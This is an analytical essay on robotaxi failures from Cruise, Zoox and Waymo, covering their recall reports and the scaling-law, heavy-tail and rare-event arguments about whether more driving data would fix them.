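The recall came a month after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. On October 3, Cruise staff had tried to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, but a bad internet connection interfered in three of the meetings, and the staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. They showed journalists a version that ended at the moment of impact. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence of deliberate deception and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

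Engineers had asked on October 3 whether to ground the fleet until they had an urgent fix, but Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. Cruise then spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out when the problem could recur. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company concluded on October 26 that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It paused its driverless cars everywhere that day.

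At the lower end of that range, a company with Cruise's record of about five million miles had a 39% chance of having already met such a case, and at the upper end a 5% chance. A fleet as large as Waymo's in 2026 would meet one every few weeks at the lower end, or every six months at the upper end. It was fair to call the crash an edge case because such crashes are rare per mile, but they would happen too often in a large fleet to be treated as negligible.

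Cruise submitted a recall report on November 2 for 950 units of its driverless software. The formal version, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), is dated November 7. It describes the defect as a risk that the car will pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground and in its path, but it gives no cause. Cars had been using the affected collision detection software for two years.

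Cruise updated the collision detection system and said that with the update the car "would have remained stationary" on October 2. But it didn't say whether the system now located collisions more accurately or stayed still after more of them. The second change would be more robust, because it would work even if the next person was lying in a position the engineers hadn't tested. The filing also mentions no change to the map, the planner or the late braking.

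Cruise installed the fix in its supervised test cars and promised to add it to the driverless ones before they returned to service. The driverless cars never returned, so the fix never had a real test.

### A fallen scooter rider beside a Zoox

The same kind of failure happened 19 months later at Zoox, which Amazon owns. On May 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was turning at low speed in San Francisco. It braked to yield, and someone on an electric scooter ran into it. Zoox said its car was stationary at the time, according to NBC Miami. The rider fell right beside the car, which then started to move. It stopped again without touching the rider, who had minor injuries and declined medical attention.

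Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes the defect more fully than Cruise's filing did. When a Zoox car was stopped or moving slower than 0.5 meters per second (1.1 mph), it could lose track of a person lying right next to it and then drive off. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

The Cruise car placed a person in the wrong spot, and the Zoox car could lose track of one altogether. In both cases the person was on the ground and almost touching the car, which is where its sensors cover the road worst. Suppose a lidar unit sits 2 meters above the road in the middle of the roof, and the edge of the roof is 1.6 meters high and 0.8 meters to the side. The lowest beam that clears the edge drops by half a meter for every meter it travels sideways. To hit the top of a person lying down, about 0.3 meters above the road, it has to travel

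(2.0 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 3.4 meters

from the middle of the car. Anyone lying within about 2.6 meters of the car's side is out of that sensor's sight. Real robotaxis carry extra sensors lower down to cover this area, so the figures only illustrate the problem. But a standing adult is visible to the roof sensor much closer in, and someone who falls over can disappear from it at the moment when the car most needs to know where they are.

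When a car can no longer detect a person, it can keep a record that the person was there a moment ago, as it should have done with the police officer behind the truck. Someone who has just hit the side of a car is probably still nearby.

Zoox gave two reasons why the problem didn't arise at higher speeds. A moving car was highly unlikely to lose track of a person in this way, and a separate system detected impacts and alerted remote staff, who would look more closely. The impact detection system is close to what Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash. Zoox didn't explain why that system failed to hold the car in place when the scooter hit it.

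Zoox halted its driverless cars after the crash, found the cause and wrote a fix within a week, and updated the whole fleet by May 21. According to Carrier Management (2025), the update improved tracking of people nearby and also stopped a car from moving when someone is close. Better tracking makes the car less likely to lose track of a fallen person, but the restriction on moving helps only if the software still detects that person or keeps a record of people it no longer detects.

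### Two Waymo cars in 2025 and 2026

On October 27, 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco's Mission District killed a neighborhood cat called KitKat. Waymo said that the car had stopped to pick up passengers and that the cat darted underneath as it was pulling away. But according to later press accounts of security-camera footage, the cat lingered around the stationary car and a woman crouched down to coax it out before the car left.

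The harmful choice came before any contact, so this wasn't post-crash behavior, but it involved the same blind area and the same decision to move off from a stop. A human driver who noticed the woman crouching beside the car and reaching underneath would wait and ask why, even without seeing the cat.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and the child stood up at once and walked to the sidewalk with minor injuries. The company called 911, and the car then moved to the side of the road and stayed there until the police let it leave.

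Like the Cruise car, the Waymo car pulled over after hitting a person. If Waymo's own account is accurate, that was reasonable, because the child had visibly walked away and the car was no longer a danger to anyone on the ground. Whether pulling over is safe depends almost entirely on knowing where the person is. Waymo didn't specify whether the software or a remote worker determined where the child was before the car moved.

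Another difference is that a bystander called 911, about two minutes after the crash. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted emergency services on October 2, 2023. A driver who hits someone is expected to get help, and when a car has no driver, the company has to do this instead.

### Why crashes leave so little data

Driverless fleets record enormous amounts of ordinary driving and almost nothing of what follows a collision with a person. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, gives an idea of the proportions. NHTSA analyzed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified as relevant to avoiding pedestrians or to its cars' behavior after a collision. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and in only five did a car actually hit one. (Cruise had called the October crash its first pedestrian injury in more than five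 million miles, but NHTSA counted three collisions with injuries. The agency gives no dates for the others, so some may have happened later or under human supervision.)

Waymo's larger fleet doesn't have much more data from the moments after a crash. At its reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it would have had about 180 in 271 million miles. If only the ten seconds after each one matter, that is half an hour of recordings out of about 18 million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 15 mph. Most of those crashes were probably between vehicles, and very few would have left anyone under a car.

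Recordings of human drivers don't teach a planner how to check under the car either. After hitting somebody, a good driver stops, gets out and looks. A planner trained to copy drivers can learn to stop, but it has no equivalent of getting out to look.

The car's actions also determine which situations it meets next. On an ordinary road, other people cause most of the unusual events, and a car records them whether it reacts well or badly. After a crash, a car that stays still records a stationary scene and perhaps an ambulance arriving. A car that moves off with someone underneath records data that hardly any other car has, such as readings from a wheel dragging on a person's leg. The Cruise car put itself in that situation 1.83 seconds after the impact, and from then on its software was interpreting data it had little chance of having learned from.

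This makes it hard to discover a bad rule from the logs. Cruise's cars were designed to pull over after many collisions, and most of those pullovers would have been harmless because nobody was under the car. Each would have looked like evidence that the rule worked. Cars that stayed still would have provided no evidence about pulling over. To compare the two choices properly, engineers need to create the dangerous case on purpose, in simulation or with a dummy on a closed course. This needn't take long. Zoox tested its fix in simulation and on real vehicles within a week of the scooter crash.

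A car needs far less data to know when to wait for a person to look than to judge when it's safe to pull over. It only has to detect that it has hit something other than a vehicle, which Cruise's system did. A strict rule to wait would need exceptions, such as for a car on a railroad crossing or next to a fire, and remote staff make mistakes too, as the school bus in Austin showed. But the staff would have had good information on October 2, because the woman's feet and lower legs were in view of the car's left side camera from the impact until the car came to rest.

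## Which of these failures more data would fix

In 11 of the 14 failures below, the car's software had detected the hazard at some point before things went wrong.

| Failure | Kind of rarity | Hazard detected? | What failed | Recorded remedy | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Unusual configuration | Yes | Classification, tracking history, path prediction and planner | Keep the tracking history; no braking delay | No real test |
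| Waymo, gates and chains, 2022–24 | Nearest to novel object | Unclear | Detection or planner | New software | No later recall |
| Cruise, jointed bus, 2023 | Unusual configuration | Yes | Path prediction | New software | No, but the fleet soon stopped |
| Cruise, October 2023, the impact | Unusual configuration | Yes, then lost | Tracking, path prediction and planner | None recorded | No test |
| Cruise, October 2023, the dragging | Post-crash behavior | Yes, in the wrong place | Collision detection and map | New collision software | No test |
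| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Unusual configuration | Yes | Path prediction | New software | No known repeat |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Unusual configuration | Yes | Damage score and map | New software and map edges | No later recall |
| Zoox, fallen scooter rider, 2025 | Post-crash behavior | Yes, then lost | Tracking | Better tracking; a rule against moving off | No known repeat |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025–26 | Rule ambiguity, loosely | Usually | Planner's ranking, recognition or a remote answer | New ranking | Yes |
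| Waymo, dark traffic lights, 2025 | Rule ambiguity | Yes | Remote assistance overloaded | Outage information for the cars | No full test |
| Waymo, floods, 2026 | Nearest to novel object | Yes, in San Antonio | Planner | Keep cars away from water; later, new software | Yes |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Unusual configuration | Sometimes | Recognition, planner or both | New software; better notice of closures | Yes |
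| Waymo, hidden police officer, 2026 | Rule ambiguity | Yes | Memory or planner | New software | Too soon to tell |
| Waymo, police traffic break, 2026 | Rule ambiguity | Not published | Probably planner | Cars taken off freeways | No test |

None of these failures is a clear-cut case of a car encountering a novel object. The best candidates, the wet concrete that trapped a Cruise car and the pit that an Apollo Go car fell into, have too little published evidence to fill in a row of the table.

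Three failures recurred after a fix: those involving school buses, floods and closed freeway lanes. They belong to three different kinds of rarity, so the kind doesn't tell us whether a fix will hold. How often the cars meet a situation seems to matter more. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week and pass roadworks every day, so the flaws in a partial fix soon show. Oddly angled tow trucks are much rarer, so a weak fix for them could appear to work for a long time.

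How much a fix helps also depends on how the causes combine. Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold before a car would hit a pole, so removing any one of them prevents the crash. A car could pass a school bus because its software ranked its goals wrongly, because it missed the flashing lights or because a remote worker gave a wrong answer, and any one of these was enough. If three such causes each produce a third of the incidents, a perfect fix for one leaves two-thirds of them. Gates and chains are an exception, because Waymo doesn't seem to have needed a second recall even though cars meet them often and the company blamed more than one cause.

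### The argument that data is enough

The best evidence that more data makes cars drive better comes from Waymo's researchers. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models to predict the movements of road users, including the Waymo car. The recordings covered 5.6 million miles, all with a human safety driver in control. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest training run used more than 100 times as much computation as the smallest.

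The prediction error fell along a smooth curve,

L(C) = aC^b + L∞,

where C is the computing power spent on training, b is negative and L∞ is a floor. Language models follow similar curves.

Several earlier studies had found that a model's error on recordings is often a poor guide to how well it drives. So the researchers gave each model a route and let it drive in 30-second simulated scenes with other traffic. A scene counted as a failure if the model caused a collision, or if it covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell as the computing budget grew, along a similar curve.

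The driving models needed a lot of data for their size. With the same computing power for training, the best one was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so more of the computing went to processing examples. By Baniodeh and colleagues' measured exponents, a tenfold increase in computing power calls for about 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the examples. They suspect the models need so much data partly because uncommon kinds of driving appear in few recordings, while most show things like driving straight ahead.

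This helps companies with large fleets, such as Waymo, whose cars now cover 5.6 million miles in about ten days. The study excluded miles driven by software, but driverless cars also record the people driving around them. Models trained only on those other road users could predict the Waymo car reasonably well, and ten miles of observing them were as useful for training as two or three miles of a person driving the Waymo car.

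Elon Musk made a similar argument for Tesla in 2016. He wrote that worldwide regulatory approval would probably take about 6 billion miles, and that Tesla's fleet was learning from just over 3 million a day. Tesla's customers have since driven far more miles with its driver-assistance software than any robotaxi fleet has covered, and a recording of a driver taking over may show a mistake by the software. But according to the claim Kothari relayed in December 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had covered 10 million miles, while Waymo had passed 270 million by June. The comparison is imperfect because Tesla relies on cameras and Waymo also uses lidar and radar. Still, a large stock of recorded driving evidently wasn't enough by itself to put Tesla ahead.

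Potter cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. The second figure matches the injury-crash rates the company published. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* and found that the crash rate per million miles is falling, although crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

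The argument for more data is good. Driving improves predictably with data, a growing fleet collects data faster, and one correction fixes every car. A large fleet also soon encounters events that most people would never see. The cars already injure people far less often than human drivers do, and the crash rate is still falling.

We can learn little about rare failures from a falling crash rate. Waymo reported no injuries from its collisions with poles, gates and chains, from passing school buses or from entering closed freeway lanes, so fixing all of these failures would hardly change its injury rate. Freedom Bunker reported that a crash between two Waymo cars in Phoenix in November sent three people to the hospital, and that crash counts toward the rate regardless of who caused it. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a lower total of harm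 is only the starting point for judging whether the cars are safe enough.

The scaling study has a different limit, because its models received only the position, heading, speed and size of each road user, the lines of the map and the state of the traffic lights. These inputs don't describe an officer's gesture, the lamps of a school bus or a pool of water. Even billions of miles in that format couldn't have taught the models to obey a gesture, because the data would be the same whether an officer was waving or standing still. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that these simple inputs are one reason the curve seems to approach a floor, along with the limited amount of data and the overlap between examples.

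The models also received only the last five seconds of each scene, so they would have no record of an officer hidden behind a truck for longer than that. But the software in Waymo's cars may well retain more than a research model does.

### How quickly new situations run out

To estimate how much a growing fleet gains from meeting new situations, suppose dangerous situations come in types, ranked from most common to rarest, and the fleet meets type i at a rate of c·i^(−s) per mile. The exponent s has to be above 1. The closer it is to 1, the larger the share of the fleet's dangerous encounters that comes from very rare types.

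After N miles, the chance that the fleet has never met type i is e^(−c·i^(−s)·N). The fleet therefore meets never-seen types at a rate of

R(N) = Σ c·i^(−s) · e^(−c·i^(−s)·N) per mile.

By then it has met nearly every type that it would expect to meet several times, and hardly any that it would expect to meet much less than once. The dividing line is where c·i^(−s)·N = 1, which means i = (cN)^(1/s). The rates of all the rarer types add up to roughly c·i^(1−s)/(s−1), and putting in that value of i gives

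R(N) ∝ N^(−(1 − 1/s)).

With s = 2, the rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the miles, so ten times the miles divides it by about 3.2. With s = 1.2, ten times the miles divides it by only about 1.5. To halve the rate, the fleet needs four times the miles when s = 2 and 64 times when s = 1.2.

There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of s for driverless cars, and the answer depends heavily on its value. Waymo's total grew about 27-fold between February 2024 and June 2026. By this formula, its rate of first encounters would have fallen about fivefold if s is 2, and by less than half if s is 1.2.

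But the number of new types per week grows as N^(1/s) if the fleet's weekly mileage grows in proportion to its total mileage. A fleet ten times as large would encounter about three times as many new types each week with s = 2, and nearly seven times as many with s = 1.2. A company can therefore get steadily safer per mile while more and more strange incidents appear in the news. The Los Angeles crash figures show the same pattern, though most of those crashes were probably ordinary.

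### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman (2018) illustrated the problem of heavy tails with two imaginary test programs. In both, a car meets something unexpected and unsafe once every million miles, and the company drives a billion miles and fixes whatever it finds. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, so each turns up about ten times and, with luck, the company fixes them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each turning up once in 100 billion miles, so the company meets only 1% of them. After it fixes those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

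*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (Safe Autonomy, 2018) concluded that a company might never reach acceptable safety by driving its cars and fixing the failures. The cars would also need a way to detect when something unexpected has happened, so they can stay safe while they are uncertain.

*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by Koopman, later added a reason to expect a heavy tail, which is that many hard cases are rare combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign changes very little, but if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car must wait until the worker turns it around. A thousand familiar things make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but their number may explain why unusual configurations fill six of the 14 rows in the table and clean novel objects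 fill none.

One reply is that the number of types isn't fixed, because it depends on how broadly each fix applies. Waymo's software change after the pole crash applied to all similar objects, so one collision led to a fix for thousands of possible ones. A car that learned to treat any line of cones as a wall would no longer face each layout as a separate type. If engineers and training can keep merging types, the tail is much thinner than you would expect from counting possible scenes. The recurring freeway incidents suggest that this is hard even for cones, which are among the most standard objects on a road.

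Another reply is that the ceiling may be high enough. Waymo has reached a much lower injury rate than human drivers despite whatever rare cases remain, and Koopman didn't establish in 2018 where the ceiling lies. He still thinks that handling enough rare cases is "easily a decade away", if it can be done at all, and that companies have quietly conceded the point by relying on remote assistance. That overstates what they have conceded, because a company might use remote workers to resolve a few awkward stops without needing them for safety. But the cases fit his account of how remote help can fail well. The car may not request help, as seems to have happened at the flooded road in San Antonio. Help may come too late, as it did for the Cruise car. Or the remote worker may be wrong, as the agent in Michigan was about the school bus in Austin.

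Koopman's definition of an edge case is harder to accept. He counts anything under-represented in the training data, and holds that a car that makes a mistake without an equipment defect is by definition under-trained. That makes every such failure a shortage of data, including Uber's decision to withhold braking for a second. The definition doesn't distinguish a car that needed more examples from one whose designers chose the wrong rule.

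### The curse of rarity

Koopman's argument is about types of event that the fleet has never encountered, while *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) is about types it has encountered too rarely to learn from.

A model learns by making small adjustments. At each step, training takes a batch of examples, calculates the change that each one calls for, and applies the average. Suppose that a fraction ρ of the examples are safety-critical and that the rest, ordinary driving, contribute nothing on average except noise. Liu and Feng compared the variance σ₁² of an average over all the examples with the variance σ₂² when only the critical ones count. Their result is

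σ₁² ≥ σ₂²/ρ.

If one example in a million is critical, training on everything takes at least a million times as many examples to reach the same precision as training on critical examples alone. The proof assumes that the typical size of the adjustment is the same for critical and ordinary examples. That assumption is most plausible early in training, before the model has mastered ordinary driving.

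The models that Baniodeh and colleagues trained give a sense of scale. They learned from batches of 512 examples, so at one in a million a critical example would turn up about once in 2,000 batches. Their whole dataset had 59.8 million recorded segments of 30 seconds, of which about 60 would be critical. (The researchers selected for interesting scenes, so the real share is probably higher.)

Liu and Feng's first remedy is to train only on the critical moments, so engineers can do a lot about the curse. Finding those moments is hard. Crashes aren't enough, because the model also has to learn from near misses, and the calm minutes before a crash contain no useful information. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, including Feng, 2024) proposed training in several stages, with rare events making up a larger share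 of the data at each one. The failure-sorting method of Gupta and colleagues can also help a company identify the kinds of failure for which it should collect more recordings.

Some of the 2022 paper is out of date. Liu and Feng wrote that no fully driverless cars were commercially available and that the technology was significantly less safe than human drivers. Waymo's injury figures now contradict the safety claim. Liu and Feng also called it "intolerably inefficient" to prove safety by driving hundreds of millions of miles, a distance Waymo has since driven with paying passengers. Their point about learning still holds because it doesn't depend on how safe the cars are. But no way of selecting examples helps with a type that the fleet has never recorded, so solving the curse of rarity would still leave Koopman's problem unsolved.

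### When one encounter isn't enough

The formula for first encounters implicitly assumes that a company needs to encounter each type only once to fix it for good. This may be true of the towed pickup, if its two collisions count as one encounter, but it is not true of the floods or the closed freeway lanes.

If a company needs several encounters to fix each type, rather than one, the rate at which its cars meet unfixed types still falls with the same exponent but is higher by a constant factor. If it needs ten, the factor is about 3.5 with s = 2 and 1.6 with s = 1.2. Types that no number of encounters will fix are a bigger problem. If they make up a tenth of the risk today, the risk can't fall below a tenth of its present level however far the fleet drives.

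The formula also assumes that once a type of failure is fixed, it stays fixed. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists software updates among the threats to any conclusion drawn from past mileage, since each one might invalidate earlier experience. Cruise's collision with the jointed bus and Waymo's trouble with school buses both followed updates, on roads where earlier versions had apparently performed better.

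It's also hard to know when two scenes belong to the same type. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight openly available driving programs on short, controlled maneuvers. Most didn't reliably pass easier versions of hard tests they had passed, for example with the other cars further away. Most also failed to complete some maneuvers from partway through after completing them from the start. Engineers usually assume that programs can do both. These programs aren't the ones in robotaxis, and the tests left out roadworks. But if commercial systems share the weakness, replaying the original incident, as Uber did after Tempe, or even a harder version of it, can't prove that a company has fixed the problem.

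Koopman cites the school bus failures as evidence that retraining may not work at all. He suspects that end-to-end models are the cause, because it's difficult to find the data that will correct an unwanted behavior. The school bus failures are weak evidence, since the recalled fault was in ranking and any training on the recordings from the Austin parking lot probably hadn't reached the cars by the time of the December violations. He may be right about end-to-end models, but testing his claim would require a company to retrain a model on the right examples and publish the results.

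### What recordings leave out

Recordings don't establish which of two conflicting goals should take priority. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind. Whether that is correct depends on how much it endangers other people and on what the car's specification forbids, and people will weigh these factors differently. Waymo's cars had a similar conflict on freeways between staying out of a closed lane and avoiding a hazard in an open one.

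A planner that copies human drivers also learns how they rank their goals. Baniodeh and colleagues used only recordings of safety drivers, who presumably wait for school buses. A planner that learned from all traffic would learn from worse examples, since five other vehicles drove past the stopped school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. Engineers can leave such recordings out, but they must first decide that waiting for children matters more than keeping traffic moving, so the ranking comes from them.

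More data also can't reveal a quantity that the sensors don't measure. Suppose one in 20 pools that look the same from 30 meters is too deep to cross. With 100 recorded pools, the software can estimate that share to within about two percentage points. With a million, the estimate is almost exact, but the software still can't tell whether the pool ahead is too deep. Schmidt and colleagues call these "observability" corner cases and argue that the missing information has to come from earlier moments or prior knowledge. For water, that could mean accurate road heights or a flood warning. For a person lying beside a car, it means a record that somebody was standing there a second ago.

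The third gap is the outcome of actions that nobody took. For example, a car that stayed still after a crash might have done harm by moving. Huang and colleagues tried to fill this gap for difficult scenes by labeling alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. An AI model proposed the labels and experts corrected them. The experts agreed with 76% of the model's first labels, compared with 85% when it explained what the driver had actually done. These labels can be useful for training, but they are judgments about risk rather than observed outcomes. Simulation can produce outcomes if somebody thinks of the situation and models it properly.

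More examples should therefore help most with unusual configurations, where the car has to recognize or predict something visible, such as a person pushing a bicycle, a pickup moving at an angle or a line of cones. They should also help with part of the rule problem, such as recognizing gestures and flashing lights, but not with deciding whose orders to follow or which rule gives way. For novel objects, they help if the dangerous property is visible. A car can see the depth of a pit at close range, but not the softness of wet concrete. For behavior after a crash, a rule would help more than examples.

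Some of the remaining faults have little to do with training, so more recordings wouldn't have fixed them. The map in Phoenix lacked the road edge beside the pole, and too few remote staff were available on the night San Francisco lost power.

### Planners on edited scenes

For the ExceptionDrive benchmark, Luo and colleagues edited hazards into real street scenes, and research planners drove into most of the hazards. A planner's other inputs stay the same as in the original scene, so any change in its path comes from the edit.

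Some planners kept to nearly the same path as before, straight into the hazard, while others reacted too little or in the wrong direction. The planner that changed its path the most still entered the danger area in 79% of scenes. On a 100-point safety score that also counts how much room the car left, the best planner, ST-P3 from 2022, scored 21, and the worst, DrivoR from 2026, scored 5, so several years of progress on routine benchmarks hadn't carried over to these scenes.

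This result supports the view that planners learn little about hazards from routine driving. It doesn't show that more data wouldn't help, because Luo and colleagues report no retraining on the edited scenes. The score is also a harsh measure of how a planner would drive, because each planner produced its path from a single moment, while a real car replans many times a second and might brake later.

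They also asked a general-purpose AI model that hadn't trained on the task to choose among five broad responses, such as slowing down, stopping or yielding. It chose acceptably 52% of the time. Then they had a second model, which knew the benchmark's list of hazard types but not the answer, write a short note about any danger in the scene. With these notes, the first model's score rose to 71%, though it was still too incautious in 29% of cases, down from 46%. Neither model had received any new driving data, so a human-written list of hazards provided some of the improvement that more miles are supposed to provide. The task was much easier than driving, though, because the model only had to choose a response, not carry it out.

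### Gaps in the record

Much of the evidence in the table comes from recall reports that the companies wrote themselves. Waymo often left the cause blank or gave two causes joined by "and/or". The column on what failed is therefore partly a reconstruction, and for the traffic break it is little more than a guess. Koopman notes that companies have an incentive to cherry-pick when they present their own safety data. The reports may still be accurate, since misleading a federal regulator carries serious risks, but outsiders can check very few of the details.

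The finding that cars usually detect the hazard may also be partly due to how failures are discovered. A car that detects a flooded lane and drives on leaves a warning in its log that engineers can search for, but if a car misses a school bus's lights and passes without hitting anyone, its log may look like that of any other drive. Austin recorded many such passes because it had put cameras on its buses. Without a collision or an outside witness, even the company may not learn that its car failed to detect something.

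Some failures also have far more witnesses than others. The video of the Waymo car at the I-280 traffic break drew more than 3.3 million views, according to Freedom Bunker, and the California Highway Patrol said it had no communication with the company about the incident. Other failures leave no filing. CBS News mentions that Waymo's cars disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, a crowd event that probably involved closed streets and police directions, but no recall report explains what the cars did or why.

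Nine of the 14 rows are Waymo's, including every failure from 2026, mainly because Waymo drives by far the most driverless miles. That doesn't mean its cars are worse, but the pattern may be specific to its software. A fleet without lidar, for example, might have more trouble with detection. Tesla's Cybercab may soon add to the record, since the Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into it one day after its launch in Austin.

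The most serious gap is that successes go unreported. Waymo's cars must have stayed out of thousands of closed freeway lanes in 2026, but the company hasn't published the number. If it reported how many closures its cars encountered before and after the June remedy, it could show whether the remedy helped.
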